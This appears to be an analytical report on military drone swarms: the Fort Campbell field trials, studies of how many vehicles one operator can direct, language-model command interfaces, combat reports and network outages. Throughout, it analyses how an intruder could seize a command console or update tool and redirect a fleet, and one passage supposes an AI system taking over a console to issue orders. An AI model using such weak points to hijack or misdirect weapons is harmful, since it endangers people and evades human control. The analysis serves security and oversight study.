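In a starting plan from Fort Campbell, the operator linked several orders to timers rather than entering them one by one. Three fixed-wing aircraft would scan the town first, quadcopters would start three more scans a minute later, and the ground robots would set off a minute after that. The plan needed only nine tactics and 14 lines, areas and points on the map to send out every available vehicle. An intruder at the console could also have used timers and tactics to direct many vehicles with few orders.

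Central software also made the swarm quick to adapt. During the Fort Campbell trial, the team decided that aircraft with low batteries should fly to a recovery point instead of landing at the nearest safe spot. The team wrote the new behaviour and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than 70 aircraft. The programmers changed one central program instead of the rules in every aircraft, which supports Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's view that central control is easier to adapt.

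But the recovery point was also a mark on the operator's map, so anyone who took over the console could have moved it and made aircraft land elsewhere as their batteries ran down.

Changing the robots' own software took longer, but the team could update 50 robots in 5 to 15 minutes with a tool that managed the whole fleet. An intruder might take control of every robot through such a tool, as well as through the console, and an altered robot might keep obeying the intruder after the rightful operator had recovered the console.

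### The people behind one user

In November 2021, a single RISE user directed 174 vehicles at once, which is a remarkable result for one person with a laptop and a mouse. But this user was part of a team:

- The swarm commander decided what the swarm should do and followed its progress, but did not send it orders.
- The swarm operator turned those decisions into orders. This was the "one user".
- The health engineer watched the network and the robots, fixed faults remotely and could command individual robots at the operator's request.
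- The field operations officer was responsible for launches, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- Eight or nine support staff moved and maintained the vehicles, and an engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network.

That makes 13 or 14 people, or about one for every 13 vehicles. CCAST also had safety spotters, people to change batteries, and someone running its dispatcher from a separate area. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures, which seems plausible, since short battery lives and the safety rules of a trial created much of the work. For now, the ratio of vehicles to operators is a better guide to who can redirect a swarm than to how many people it takes to run one.

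Involving more people didn't spread the authority to assign tasks. The commander and the operator worked together, but orders went from the operator's laptop to PyC2 and then to the robots. The commander's approval appears to have been a procedural step that the robots didn't check. The command message that Taranta and colleagues describe has one field for its type and another for a block of text, but no separate field for a signature. The text could have contained a signature, though, and the radios may have had their own protection.

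Most of the work was also simple for a swarm of this size. The swarm mainly scanned the town from outside, and in one run with 100 robots it found 600 of the tags in about 20 minutes. The ground robots could not steer accurately enough to enter buildings reliably, so the team mostly took part in the first phase of the mission rather than the later raids. Taranta and colleagues expect assaults to need more kinds of order, so one user might not manage 174 vehicles as easily in a real fight.

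The mesh let robots communicate without a hub, so one ground radio could fail without cutting off the rest. Taranta and colleagues credit the mesh with eliminating single points of failure, which is fair as a description of the radio network. But they also call PyC2 "a fracture critical component". If it failed or lost contact with a robot, the operator couldn't give that robot new tasks. The team plans to run PyC2 on the robots, so that losing one computer would no longer stop the swarm from receiving tasks.

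This would add machines from which an intruder might command the whole fleet, as a spare command node would, unless the robots checked who had authorised a task before bidding on it.

RISE's operator could bypass PyC2 for one command, using a separate emergency channel to make all the aircraft land immediately and shut off their motors. An intruder who seized only this channel could end the flight but not send the aircraft to a new target. The channel had no effect on the 90 ground robots, and the aircraft would come down wherever they were.

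### Drone shows and outdoor flocks

Gábor Vásárhelyi has worked with both centralized and decentralized swarms. His research team flew outdoor flocks of 50 to 100 quadcopters and simulated flocks of up to 5,000. In 2015, the team founded a company based on this research, but the market for large decentralized swarms never developed, and the company turned to drone shows. In *Drone swarms* (July 2026), he wrote that centrally controlled fleets could already reach several thousand drones.

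One of his reasons is predictability. A central planner can fix every drone's path in space and time, so the operator can check the flight in advance and repeat it exactly. A decentralized flock works out its paths as it flies. Vásárhelyi found that enlarging such a flock is one of the hardest problems, because many drones reacting to each other can behave chaotically, although supporters often say it is easy.

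Predictable flights are also easier to certify. Engineers can test one control program, and investigators can more easily find out what went wrong and who was responsible. The drones can be simpler and therefore cheaper, and a small saving per drone adds up in a fleet of thousands. Vásárhelyi adds that few operators want to give up direct control, especially when they are already struggling to move from one drone to many.

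His company profits from centrally controlled shows, but he began as a firm believer in decentralization, which makes his change of mind more persuasive. The argument about cost is probably weaker for military swarms. The Naval Postgraduate School aimed to keep the cost of each aircraft to about 1,000 dollars, excluding labour, and still gave it a computer that could take part in group decisions. But those aircraft flew in open sky, and drones that navigate between buildings need better sensors and more computing power.

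Drone shows are also a much easier setting than a battlefield, because nobody jams the radio, shoots at the drones or tries to take them over. Vásárhelyi reports stable radio links over typical show distances and positions accurate to within centimetres. The OFFSET vehicles lost contact behind buildings, and their position estimates could be off by metres. A central planner that depends on good links and exact positions could do much worse in those conditions.

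A show with several thousand drones doesn't prove that one station can retask that many in flight, because each drone can follow a path stored before takeoff. Vásárhelyi counts a swarm as centrally controlled if a station prepares its flight before takeoff, even if the station doesn't change the plan afterwards. An intruder would have the best chance of redirecting such a fleet by changing the path files before launch. RISE used far fewer vehicles, but its operator gave them new tasks throughout missions of up to three and a half hours.

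Vásárhelyi thinks a hybrid will usually work best. Drones should decide locally where this clearly helps, such as when avoiding a last-minute collision, adapting to each other on a shared task or processing sensor data. Central control should handle as much of the rest as possible. RISE and CCAST came close to this, since their central software chose a vehicle for each task and the vehicle found its own way there.

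## Studies of how many vehicles one person can direct

One RISE operator gave orders to 174 vehicles, far more than earlier research on robot operators would suggest was possible. Much of that research measures fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can direct with acceptable performance.

### The fan-out formula

Taranta and colleagues give the usual formula, which they trace to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

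$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{neglect time}+\text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long it takes to give the vehicle new instructions. If a drone can operate alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can direct, is (50 + 10) / 10 = 6. The operator spends 10 seconds on the first drone and 10 on each of the other five, then returns to the first just as its 50 seconds run out. With a seventh drone, every drone would go 10 seconds too long without attention.

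This schedule works only if the drones need attention in turn. If they need it at random times with the same averages, a standard queueing model predicts that about one of the six will be waiting at any moment while the operator deals with another. The formula is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Fan-out rises when the vehicles can do more on their own or the operator can instruct them faster. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, the first robot took up about 43 percent of the operator's time and the second about 60 percent.

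Other early studies found somewhat higher limits, though the limits depend heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes tests by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated search robots. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Taranta and colleagues cite a 2009 study that put the limit at eight to twelve.

An operator who spends ten seconds on each of a hundred drones can return to each one only about every 17 minutes. The CCAST aircraft at Fort Campbell had batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so at that rate each would have received about one instruction per flight.

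### One order for the whole group

When every drone needs its own order, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of drones. It can grow even faster if the operator also has to coordinate the drones with each other. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners. The operator has to keep switching between the robots to move the box and keep it straight.

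An order to the whole group avoids this. Drawing one on a map might take 30 seconds, whether it is for ten drones or a hundred. Players of strategy games such as StarCraft command armies this way. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, the user draws how the rovers should spread over an area, and the system sends that pattern to every rover.

But the number of problems still grows with the swarm. If each drone has a one-in-fifty chance of running into a problem in any minute, ten drones will have one problem every five minutes on average, and a hundred will have two every minute. So whether one person can direct a hundred drones depends mostly on how many of these problems the drones can solve without help.

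### Two commanders at Fort Campbell

The most detailed workload measurements with real vehicles come from the CCAST trial in November 2021. Adams and colleagues studied two commanders who had been on the team since 2017 and had helped develop the system. Both spent three to eight hours a week using its virtual-reality interface, so new operators might find the work much harder.

The commander on duty wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter on the table recorded noise. Every five seconds, software combined these measurements into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. The software had been trained on data from an earlier experiment in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft.

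The researchers couldn't measure visual workload, which is probably a large part of watching a swarm, because their eye tracker didn't fit with the headset. They used an average from a model instead. The noise meter worked on only five shifts, and even then it produced just 22 percent of the expected readings. The researchers filled the gaps with random values from a realistic range.

Of the software's 12,181 usable estimates of the commanders' workload, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range. Eight of the twelve shifts had at least one such estimate, and the longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the software's estimates.

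The number of vehicles doesn't explain the overloads well. The shift with the highest share of overload estimates, 9 percent, involved only 26 simulated vehicles and took place in a hotel conference room. The longest overload came when the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to send orders to 30 simulated vehicles.

On 16 November, the commander had 91 real vehicles, and important visitors were watching. During the first 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates were in the overload range. After the visitors left, the share fell to 5 percent, even though the team added 30 simulated vehicles. The commander reported high stress during the visit, and this stress probably raised the estimates, which rely partly on heart rate and breathing.

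Choosing vehicles one at a time was a clearer cause of strain. One commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose them. In one early shift, this commander had to pick simulated quadcopters from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Group-level orders save effort only if the commander can rely on the software to choose the vehicles.

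Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but they don't score how well or count mistaken orders. The study is therefore better evidence that the workload was bearable than that the commanders had good control of the swarm. One commander said "we were flying blind" at a point when the vehicles' position reports were at least half a minute late, but the team kept giving orders.

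In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. The comparison fits the system at its best, but the commanders' hardest moments came when a plan failed and they had to direct individual vehicles.

### Watching drones and rescuing them

Two later studies reached very different conclusions about fleet size, probably because their operators had different jobs.

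Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company that collaborated on the study. The pilots supervised an average of about 30 simulated drones in one session and 76 in another. Their workload did not rise significantly with the larger fleet and never reached overload. The researchers say this debunks the theory that pilots perform worse with more aircraft.

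That conclusion goes too far. The pilots always managed the larger fleet second, so practice may have hidden any harm from the extra drones. They also had very little to do for each drone, because the software assigned and flew the deliveries. Their main decision was whether to pause new departures.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced pilots a more demanding job. The pilots used a mixed-reality headset to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings. They could change a drone's route and sometimes had to fly one manually when it lost satellite navigation. The number of these failures rose in proportion to the size of the fleet. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

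| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pilots' own workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots lost track of individual drones much faster than they lost track of the mission. With 15 drones, several pilots stopped trying to improve the plan and mostly reacted to alerts. The fall in points covered per drone is less informative, because 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 points and may have started to run out of points to cover.

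Xu and colleagues estimate a fan-out of 10.6, which they treat as an upper limit because real drones would need more attention. The estimate falls within the older range of eight to twelve. The Wing result doesn't contradict it, because a drone that almost never needs its pilot has a very long neglect time. Each study had only six pilots, too few to set a reliable limit.

### Sudden changes in swarm size

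Most studies keep the number of drones fixed during a task, but a real swarm loses drones and receives reinforcements. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder when more of the robots were active. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how changing the swarm's size between tasks affects workload.

The 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload. In the first study, 16 participants watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm size changed by two drones at a time. In the second, 18 participants watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16.

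Adding or removing two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, but it affected how hard the task felt. At a given swarm size, people generally reported the same or lower workload if the swarm had just grown, and the same or higher workload if it had just shrunk. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases let people adjust gradually, and that people still feel some of the strain of a larger swarm after it shrinks.

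When the number of drones changed by eight or more, this workload pattern disappeared. Instead, people became less accurate after a large increase and slightly more accurate after a large decrease. Some said they felt panicked when the number rose sharply.

This could matter for a fleet divided into cells, because an officer who takes over a colleague's ten drones goes from ten to twenty at once, the kind of jump that reduced accuracy. Handing them over a few at a time might help. But the participants only watched short clips and gave no orders, so the study provides little evidence about how well they would have commanded the drones.

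### Orders in plain language

Language models could make group-level orders even easier to give. An orchestrator is software that turns one person's stated intent into orders for many different vehicles, and the Pentagon has held a contest to develop one. Researchers have built several small versions. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) describes a system that lets users command a swarm by text or voice, and reports high user satisfaction in a preliminary evaluation.

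*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports that its interface cut average mission time by 64.2 percent and reduced workload compared with writing code by hand. An operator with a good map interface would be harder to outperform.

In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model. They were under less strain when a plan ran without their help and more when it failed and they had to consult the model again. Failures caused much of their work, as they did at Fort Campbell.

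*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns one instruction into a mission for several drones. Its 255 simulated missions used one to five drones and no human operators, so they can't show how many drones a person could direct this way. These interfaces also give the operator something new to check, such as whether the software has chosen the right valley when told to "search the next valley".

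### Fewer operators and faster orders

If one person can direct eight to twelve vehicles, a fleet of a hundred needs nine to thirteen operators. Anyone who wanted to misuse the whole fleet would have to persuade, deceive or replace all of them. Orders addressed to a group of vehicles remove that obstacle. On 16 November at Fort Campbell, one commander issued a single order meant for close to sixty vehicles.

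Group-level orders also save an intruder time. If the intruder has to redirect a hundred drones one by one, the rightful operator might notice and intervene before the intruder finishes, but a single order to the whole group leaves almost no time to do so.

Fan-out limits how many drones a person can misuse alone, but it doesn't limit software in the same way. An AI system that had taken over a console could send a hundred separate orders almost instantly, so it wouldn't need group-level orders.

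The trials show directly that one order can move many vehicles. An operator watching a hundred of them might miss a false order, but this is only an inference, because none of the studies planted one to test whether the operator would notice.

The closest evidence is mixed. In Adams and colleagues' test of Wing pilots, a report of bad weather should have led the pilots to pause departures. With about 30 drones, four of the six pilots had not reacted two minutes after the report appeared, and three still hadn't after more than five. The pilots knew roughly when to expect a new report, and none was overloaded, so an operator with a comfortable workload can still miss an important change. The pilots did better in the second session, with more drones, probably because they had learned what to look for.

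Xu and colleagues' pilots kept a fairly good sense of the overall mission even with 15 drones. An operator would probably notice if an intruder ordered a hundred drones to turn around at once. The intruder might do better to redirect only a few, or to give an order that looks routine, such as a small change to the search area.

An operator who notices something odd may not know who ordered it. In the last Fort Campbell shift, two CCAST commanders directed the same swarm from separate consoles, and neither could see the other's orders until they had been sent. One said it took extra effort to work out whose orders had caused something near the boundary between their areas. The researchers couldn't tell afterwards either, because the system's log did not record which commander had sent each order. An intruder at a second console could have exploited this confusion. Labelling every order with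 its sender, both in the log and on every commander's display, would be a simple way to reduce the confusion.

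## Swarms in combat and military service

Field trials and operator studies suggest that one person can give orders to a hundred or more drones, but reports from wars describe much smaller groups. The largest groups that reportedly coordinated their own attacks had seven or eight drones. Manufacturers and state media advertise swarms of 96, more than 200 and 690.

| System | Largest group reported in combat | Largest number advertised | Who advertises it |
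| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swarmer's software (Ukraine) | 8 | 690 | The company |
| V2U attack drone (Russia) | 7 | – | – |
| Grom and its small drones (Russia) | None | 10 | The manufacturer |
| Elbit's drones over Gaza (Israel) | "A small number" | – | – |
| Atlas (China) | None | 96 | State television |
| Military university's test swarm (China) | None | More than 200 | State television |
| Saab's swarm software (Sweden) | None | 100 | Saab |

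The combat figures are also uncertain, although neither comes from someone selling a swarm. The number eight comes from a Ukrainian officer's report of what other units had done, and the number seven comes from a Ukrainian expert who inspects recovered drones.

### Ukraine's groups of three

Ukrainian forces have used software from a local company, Swarmer, since 2024. The fullest account of how they use it is To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2025. An officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times told the newspaper that he typically flies three drones. A common attack on a Russian trench goes like this:

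1. An operator gives the drones an area to search and the command to attack when they spot an enemy position.
2. A reconnaissance drone maps the route for two other drones, which carry small bombs.
3. The drones decide among themselves which of them releases its bombs, and when.

Swarmer told the newspaper that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. But according to the officer, the command to engage comes before the drones have found anything. Both statements can be true if the company counts that early command as the decision to fire. Serhii Kupriienko, who runs Swarmer, has since compared the arrangement to a "kill box", an area where whoever assigns the task must make sure there are no civilians. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, quotes him as saying that the drones follow preset priorities and don't decide for themselves what to do.

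A planner, a drone operator and a navigator run such a mission. The officer said it would take nine people without the software. That is a large reduction for an army short of soldiers, but the mission still needs one person per drone, and the ratio improves only when the same crew flies a bigger group. The officer did not mention any rule requiring the planner or navigator to approve the operator's order, so an intruder at the operator's controls could probably send all three drones to the wrong area.

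It is less clear whether anyone can retask the group after launch. Kupriienko said that a person can step in when something goes wrong with a single drone, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". This seems more likely to mean that nobody can fly so many drones by hand than that nobody can reach them at all, because Kupriienko also described one operator supervising the whole mission. In the first case, the operator might still be able to send the drones a new search area, whereas in the second, neither the operator nor an intruder could redirect them.

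Kupriienko defines a swarm narrowly, as a group in which every member knows everything about the others and decides without a leader. The trench attacks fit this definition only loosely. The bombers follow a route that the reconnaissance drone has mapped, so a compromised reconnaissance drone could misdirect both bombers.

Swarmer says one swarm can now include up to 690 drones. By September 2025 it had tested the software with up to 25 drones and was preparing a test with more than 100. By May 2026 it had spent six or seven months preparing the software for groups of ten or more FPVs, the small drones that a pilot normally flies through a video link. The figure of 690 therefore looks more like a design limit than a number anyone has flown in battle. Swarmer listed its shares on Nasdaq in March 2026, which gives it a reason to advertise large numbers.

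Its other headline figure, more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, gives little indication of swarm size because it doesn't show how many drones flew on each mission or how far they coordinated. Kupriienko conceded that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread. After the Journal's report, Ukraine's Arms Monitor pointed out that specialist outlets disagree about how far Ukraine has progressed. Some described tests or isolated cases.

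Network load and cost are practical reasons to keep the groups small. The officer said the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, a problem RISE also had with its mesh in the American trials. The software also makes each drone more expensive, and Ukraine loses drones in enormous numbers. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the Journal that many people would not call these operations full swarms, but that even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive.

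### A hundred drones with a hundred pilots

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases in an operation called Spider's Web. Small quadcopters took off from trucks parked near the bases, one of which was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones and the same number of operators took part.

The 117 drones were about fifteen times as many as in the largest reported Swarmer group, but people coordinated them. If each drone really had its own pilot, an intruder would have had to take over 117 consoles, or exploit a flaw they shared, to redirect all the drones. A commander who wanted to turn the drones on a city would have needed the pilots to cooperate, and some might have refused.

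The operation had some common points of failure. The drones reportedly used Russian mobile phone networks, so Russia might have cut off many of them at once by shutting down service near the bases. However, the security service said that onboard software could continue an attack after a drone lost its signal. Operators also had to open the trucks' roofs by remote control, and an intruder who took over that control could have kept a whole truckload of drones on the ground. Neither weakness would have let anyone choose new targets for the fleet.

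Most of the war's attack drones are more like those in Spider's Web than Swarmer's groups. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2, a cheap Russian drone, in September 2025 alone. An operator picks the target, and a simple vision program steers the drone for the last stretch, even if jamming has broken the link. Thousands of such drones can be in use along the front without communicating with each other.

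The word "swarm" doesn't distinguish these cases. In Ukrinform's *DIU demonstrates drones used to attack Russian military targets*, Ukrainian military intelligence announces that "a swarm of drones is ready to take off", meaning a batch of long-range drones that each carry 75 kilograms of explosives. Nothing in the announcement suggests that they coordinate in the air.

### The V2U, a drone with no link to its operator

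Russia's V2U comes closest to a swarm that nobody can redirect. It is a small propeller-driven drone that dives into its target with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Its first known combat use was in February 2025, and Russia has used it in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day.

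Ukrainian military intelligence believes that the V2U can navigate by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground, and can search for and select targets by itself. The drones in a group have wings painted in different colours, which Beskrestnov thinks they use to recognise each other and hold formation. CSIS describes six or seven drones flying at staggered heights to keep each other in view. When air defences hit one, the rest take evasive action and then regroup.

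If this is right, the V2U is a combat example of Scharre's emergent coordination, in which drones react to what they see each other do. But CSIS describes the visual link as an inference from the paint and the observed behaviour. Ukrainian military intelligence did not address swarming in its June 2025 findings on the drone.

The best-known incident took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles outside a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS adds that the drones had left a preplanned mission to attack, and treats the attack as evidence that they chose the target as a group.

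The dates weaken that conclusion, because V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still carried LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks and could let an operator fly the drone by hand. So a person may have picked the target in May, at least for the first drone. The stronger evidence comes from October and November, when Ukraine recovered V2Us with no modem or other means of outside communication.

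A V2U of this later kind has no inbound link, so its crew can't retask it or call it back, even if it mistakes something else for a target. An intruder would have to tamper with the target-recognition software or the stored images before launch. If one office prepares that software for every unit, one change there could affect all the V2Us launched afterwards.

Coordination by sight might create another weakness, because the other side could perhaps paint a decoy in the right colours and fly it into the formation. No outsider has described the rules that determine whether the V2Us would follow it.

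### Russian drones that share information

Other Russian drones seem to be communicating more instead. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), the military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi explains that mesh radios let the drones pass information directly to each other and change their routes during an attack. A cruise missile, by contrast, follows the route it started with.

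Khrapchynskyi's description could mean that either the drones or someone in Russia picks the new route, and the difference matters a great deal to who controls the fleet. If the drones pick the route, the mesh spreads warnings and the mission doesn't change. If someone in Russia picks it, each drone in the chain also relays orders, and a person with the right credentials could use the chain to redirect drones far beyond the range of one transmitter.

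Some reports of Russian swarms rest on little evidence. In *Russia is Testing “Mini Shahed” Drone Built for Swarm Strikes, Ukraine Warns*, Khomenko describes a drone examined by Ukrainian military intelligence, a smaller relative of the Iranian-designed Shahed. Although the headline says the drone was built for swarm strikes, Khomenko suggests only that it may signal a move towards more advanced networking and control.

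The Grom, Russia's most detailed public design for a swarm, has not appeared in combat. The manufacturer Kronshtadt presented it in 2021 as a large uncrewed aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones, give them new tasks in flight and let another drone take over if a leader was lost. This is leader-follower control with a replacement rule. CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had fielded the Grom, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm any use. It was still in development in 2024, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

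### Israel over Gaza in 2021

Israel used coordinated drones in combat several years before Ukraine did. During the eleven-day conflict of May 2021, a company of its Paratroopers Brigade flew small groups of quadcopters over the southern Gaza Strip to find hidden rocket launchers. The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021) explains that each drone watched its own area. When one detected a launch, other aircraft or ground units attacked the site. The company flew more than 30 sorties, according to its commander.

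Humans decided what to strike. According to Defense Update, soldiers at the company's command post assessed the targets and attacked the ones they selected, all within minutes. An app on tablet computers combined the drones' findings with other intelligence. In Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, called the Israeli swarm a true drone swarm, but a small one controlled by humans, with no sign that it had decided whom to kill.

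The drones themselves seem to have done only a modest part of the work, which was to coordinate their search. Nobody has published how many flew together, how many people ran them or whether the company could redirect them to new areas in flight, although it would be difficult to support attacks within minutes without that ability. An intruder in the command post would have gained less from the drones than from the mortars, missiles and aircraft that acted on their reports. Those weapons were not part of the swarm, but the intruder could have misdirected them by feeding in false sightings.

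Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, doubted that Israel's drone attack in Gaza was the first swarm attack in the world and called it one of the first that Israel had officially acknowledged. Inbar counts a synchronised light show as a swarm, but not the attack on Saudi Arabia's Aramco oil facility, in which several drones and cruise missiles struck without coordinating in flight. The published reports don't show whether the drones over Gaza worked as equals or followed a leader.

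Israel's ground forces recommended converting every combat support company in the regular army to the new model within a year. Yet by September 2025 the military did not appear to have discussed swarming in public again. Some experts told the Wall Street Journal that the technology may have run into difficulties, but secrecy would explain the silence equally well.

### China's one-operator displays

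Chinese state television has shown two drone swarms, each supposedly controlled by one person. One of them, broadcast in January 2026, was in a test by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2026) summarises the claim that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones, which divide tasks among themselves and switch between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. A researcher at the university said that the drones can plan their own paths and keep searching when jammed.

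The trade publication DroneXL (2026) sensibly interprets "control" to mean that the soldier probably sets objectives and watches a screen while software handles flight paths, spacing and the division of tasks. The test almost certainly took place in good weather over mapped ground, with nobody shooting at the drones.

That reading makes the number plausible. RISE's single operator directed nearly as many real vehicles, among buildings rather than in open sky. Nobody outside China can confirm how the swarm behaves under serious jamming.

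The second system, Atlas, comes from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation and is closer to a finished weapon. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes a launch vehicle that carries 48 fixed-wing drones, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. One operator can reportedly control up to 96 drones, or two full launchers. The crew can choose the mix of drones and their launch order, for example sending reconnaissance drones first or jamming drones ahead of attack drones.

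The vehicle releases a drone every three seconds, so it would need about two minutes and 20 seconds to launch all 48. The Naval Postgraduate School took 28 minutes to launch 50 in 2015. Fast launching is useful against an enemy's air defences, but if someone misused the command vehicle, the rightful officers would have very little time to notice before every drone was in the air.

In the broadcast, Atlas had to find a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets on a test range. An engineer at the scene said it identified the right one without help, and the footage shows one drone hitting it. A person presumably told the system beforehand what kind of vehicle to look for. The broadcaster didn't say how many drones were in the air, so the figure of 96 is still only a stated capacity.

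The company's engineers go further, saying that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The institute finds this somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian firms have announced similar advances, but those announcements are also only claims, so they are weak support.

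If the engineers are right, Atlas has the same weakness as the simulated mothership: an intruder could send a false order and then cut the link. The published descriptions don't cover whether the drones stop following the last order after a set time or check who sent it.

### European trials

European armies are at an earlier stage. Saab and the Swedish armed forces announced in January 2025 that they were developing software to let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once, and planned to try it in an exercise that March. The French company Thales demonstrated its COHESION system in October 2024. Thales said the drones could share information about targets and work out joint tactics, while people still made the critical decisions and could adjust how much the drones did alone.

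Both descriptions come from the makers. In both systems, a human operator stays in charge of the mission and the software does much of the detailed planning, as in Swarmer's and the Chinese designs. Saab's figure of a hundred drones is a goal for its software, and a trial with soldiers would be needed to show how many drones a unit can launch, stay in contact with and redirect in an Arctic winter.

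### Telling the designs apart from outside

Film of seven drones circling a village would look the same whether a station had sent each drone a path, six were copying a leader, or all seven had chosen the circle together.

Observers can learn more from how a group responds to losses. If it stops coordinating whenever one particular drone goes down, it probably had a fixed leader. If it regroups no matter which drone is hit, it has either no leader or a rule for replacing one, and it is hard to tell which from the ground. The accounts of V2Us regrouping would be more useful if they included the position of the lost drone.

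Wreckage shows a drone's limits more reliably than its capabilities. A V2U without a modem can't have taken orders from a distant station in flight, but it could have been following a route loaded beforehand. A mesh radio in a wreck proves that the drone could exchange messages, but doesn't show whether they were warnings, votes or commands.

Investigators need the software or the crew's procedures to learn who may set the mission. Ukrainian specialists have recovered some of the V2U's software, which suggested to them that Russia was working on a version for carrying supplies. Similar analysis of a networked drone could show whether it accepts a new mission after launch and what proof it requires first. An army that found a weakness in this process would have good reason to keep it secret, so the most useful facts about captured drones may be the last to become public.

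Secrecy also means that someone may have flown a larger swarm in combat than any report mentions. But according to CSIS, Russia has often sent experimental and half-finished systems to the front and would probably have used a large swarm if it had a working one. JISS, an Israeli research institute, sees a gap between Ukraine's ambitions for autonomous warfare and what it can do reliably on a broad scale. Hundreds of drones acting together would also be hard to hide over a front that both sides film all day.

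## Outages, hijackings and remote shut-offs

Combat reports rarely show who could have redirected a group of drones in flight. Failures can be more informative, because devices that all stop working at once probably depended on the same thing. The table lists five such failures, along with the loss of a single American spy drone for comparison. In most of them, the rightful users lost control or service, but no one else became able to give new orders.

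| Case | The single point | What depended on it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starlink outage, August 2025 | A satellite network | Two dozen US Navy drone boats, among millions of users | No control for almost an hour |
| Starlink registration, February 2026 | A list of approved terminals | Every Starlink terminal in Ukraine | Russian forces lost thousands of terminals |
| Starshield speed limit, October 2026 | A supplier's speed setting | Ukrainian drones and vehicles with military terminals | Fast drones lost their links over about ten days |
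| Viasat attack, February 2022 | A management network | Tens of thousands of modems | Modems went offline until someone reset or replaced them |
| "1001" software attack, July 2025 | Distribution servers | Laptops at more than 400 service centres | The centres stopped converting drones |
| RQ-170 loss, December 2011 | Disputed | One aircraft | Iran captured it almost intact |

### Two dozen boats adrift

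In August 2025, the US Navy was testing two dozen uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide. The boats drifted for almost an hour. This account comes from Jeans (2026), *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*, which drew on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy would struggle to shoot down enough of them to disable the network. Having so many satellites didn't help the Navy, because a fault they all shared took down the whole network at once.

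The Navy already knew its radio links were weak. In tests in April 2025, Starlink had struggled to carry enough data for several boats and flying drones at once. The safety report also cited problems with radios from one supplier and a network system from another, so a backup link might have had problems too.

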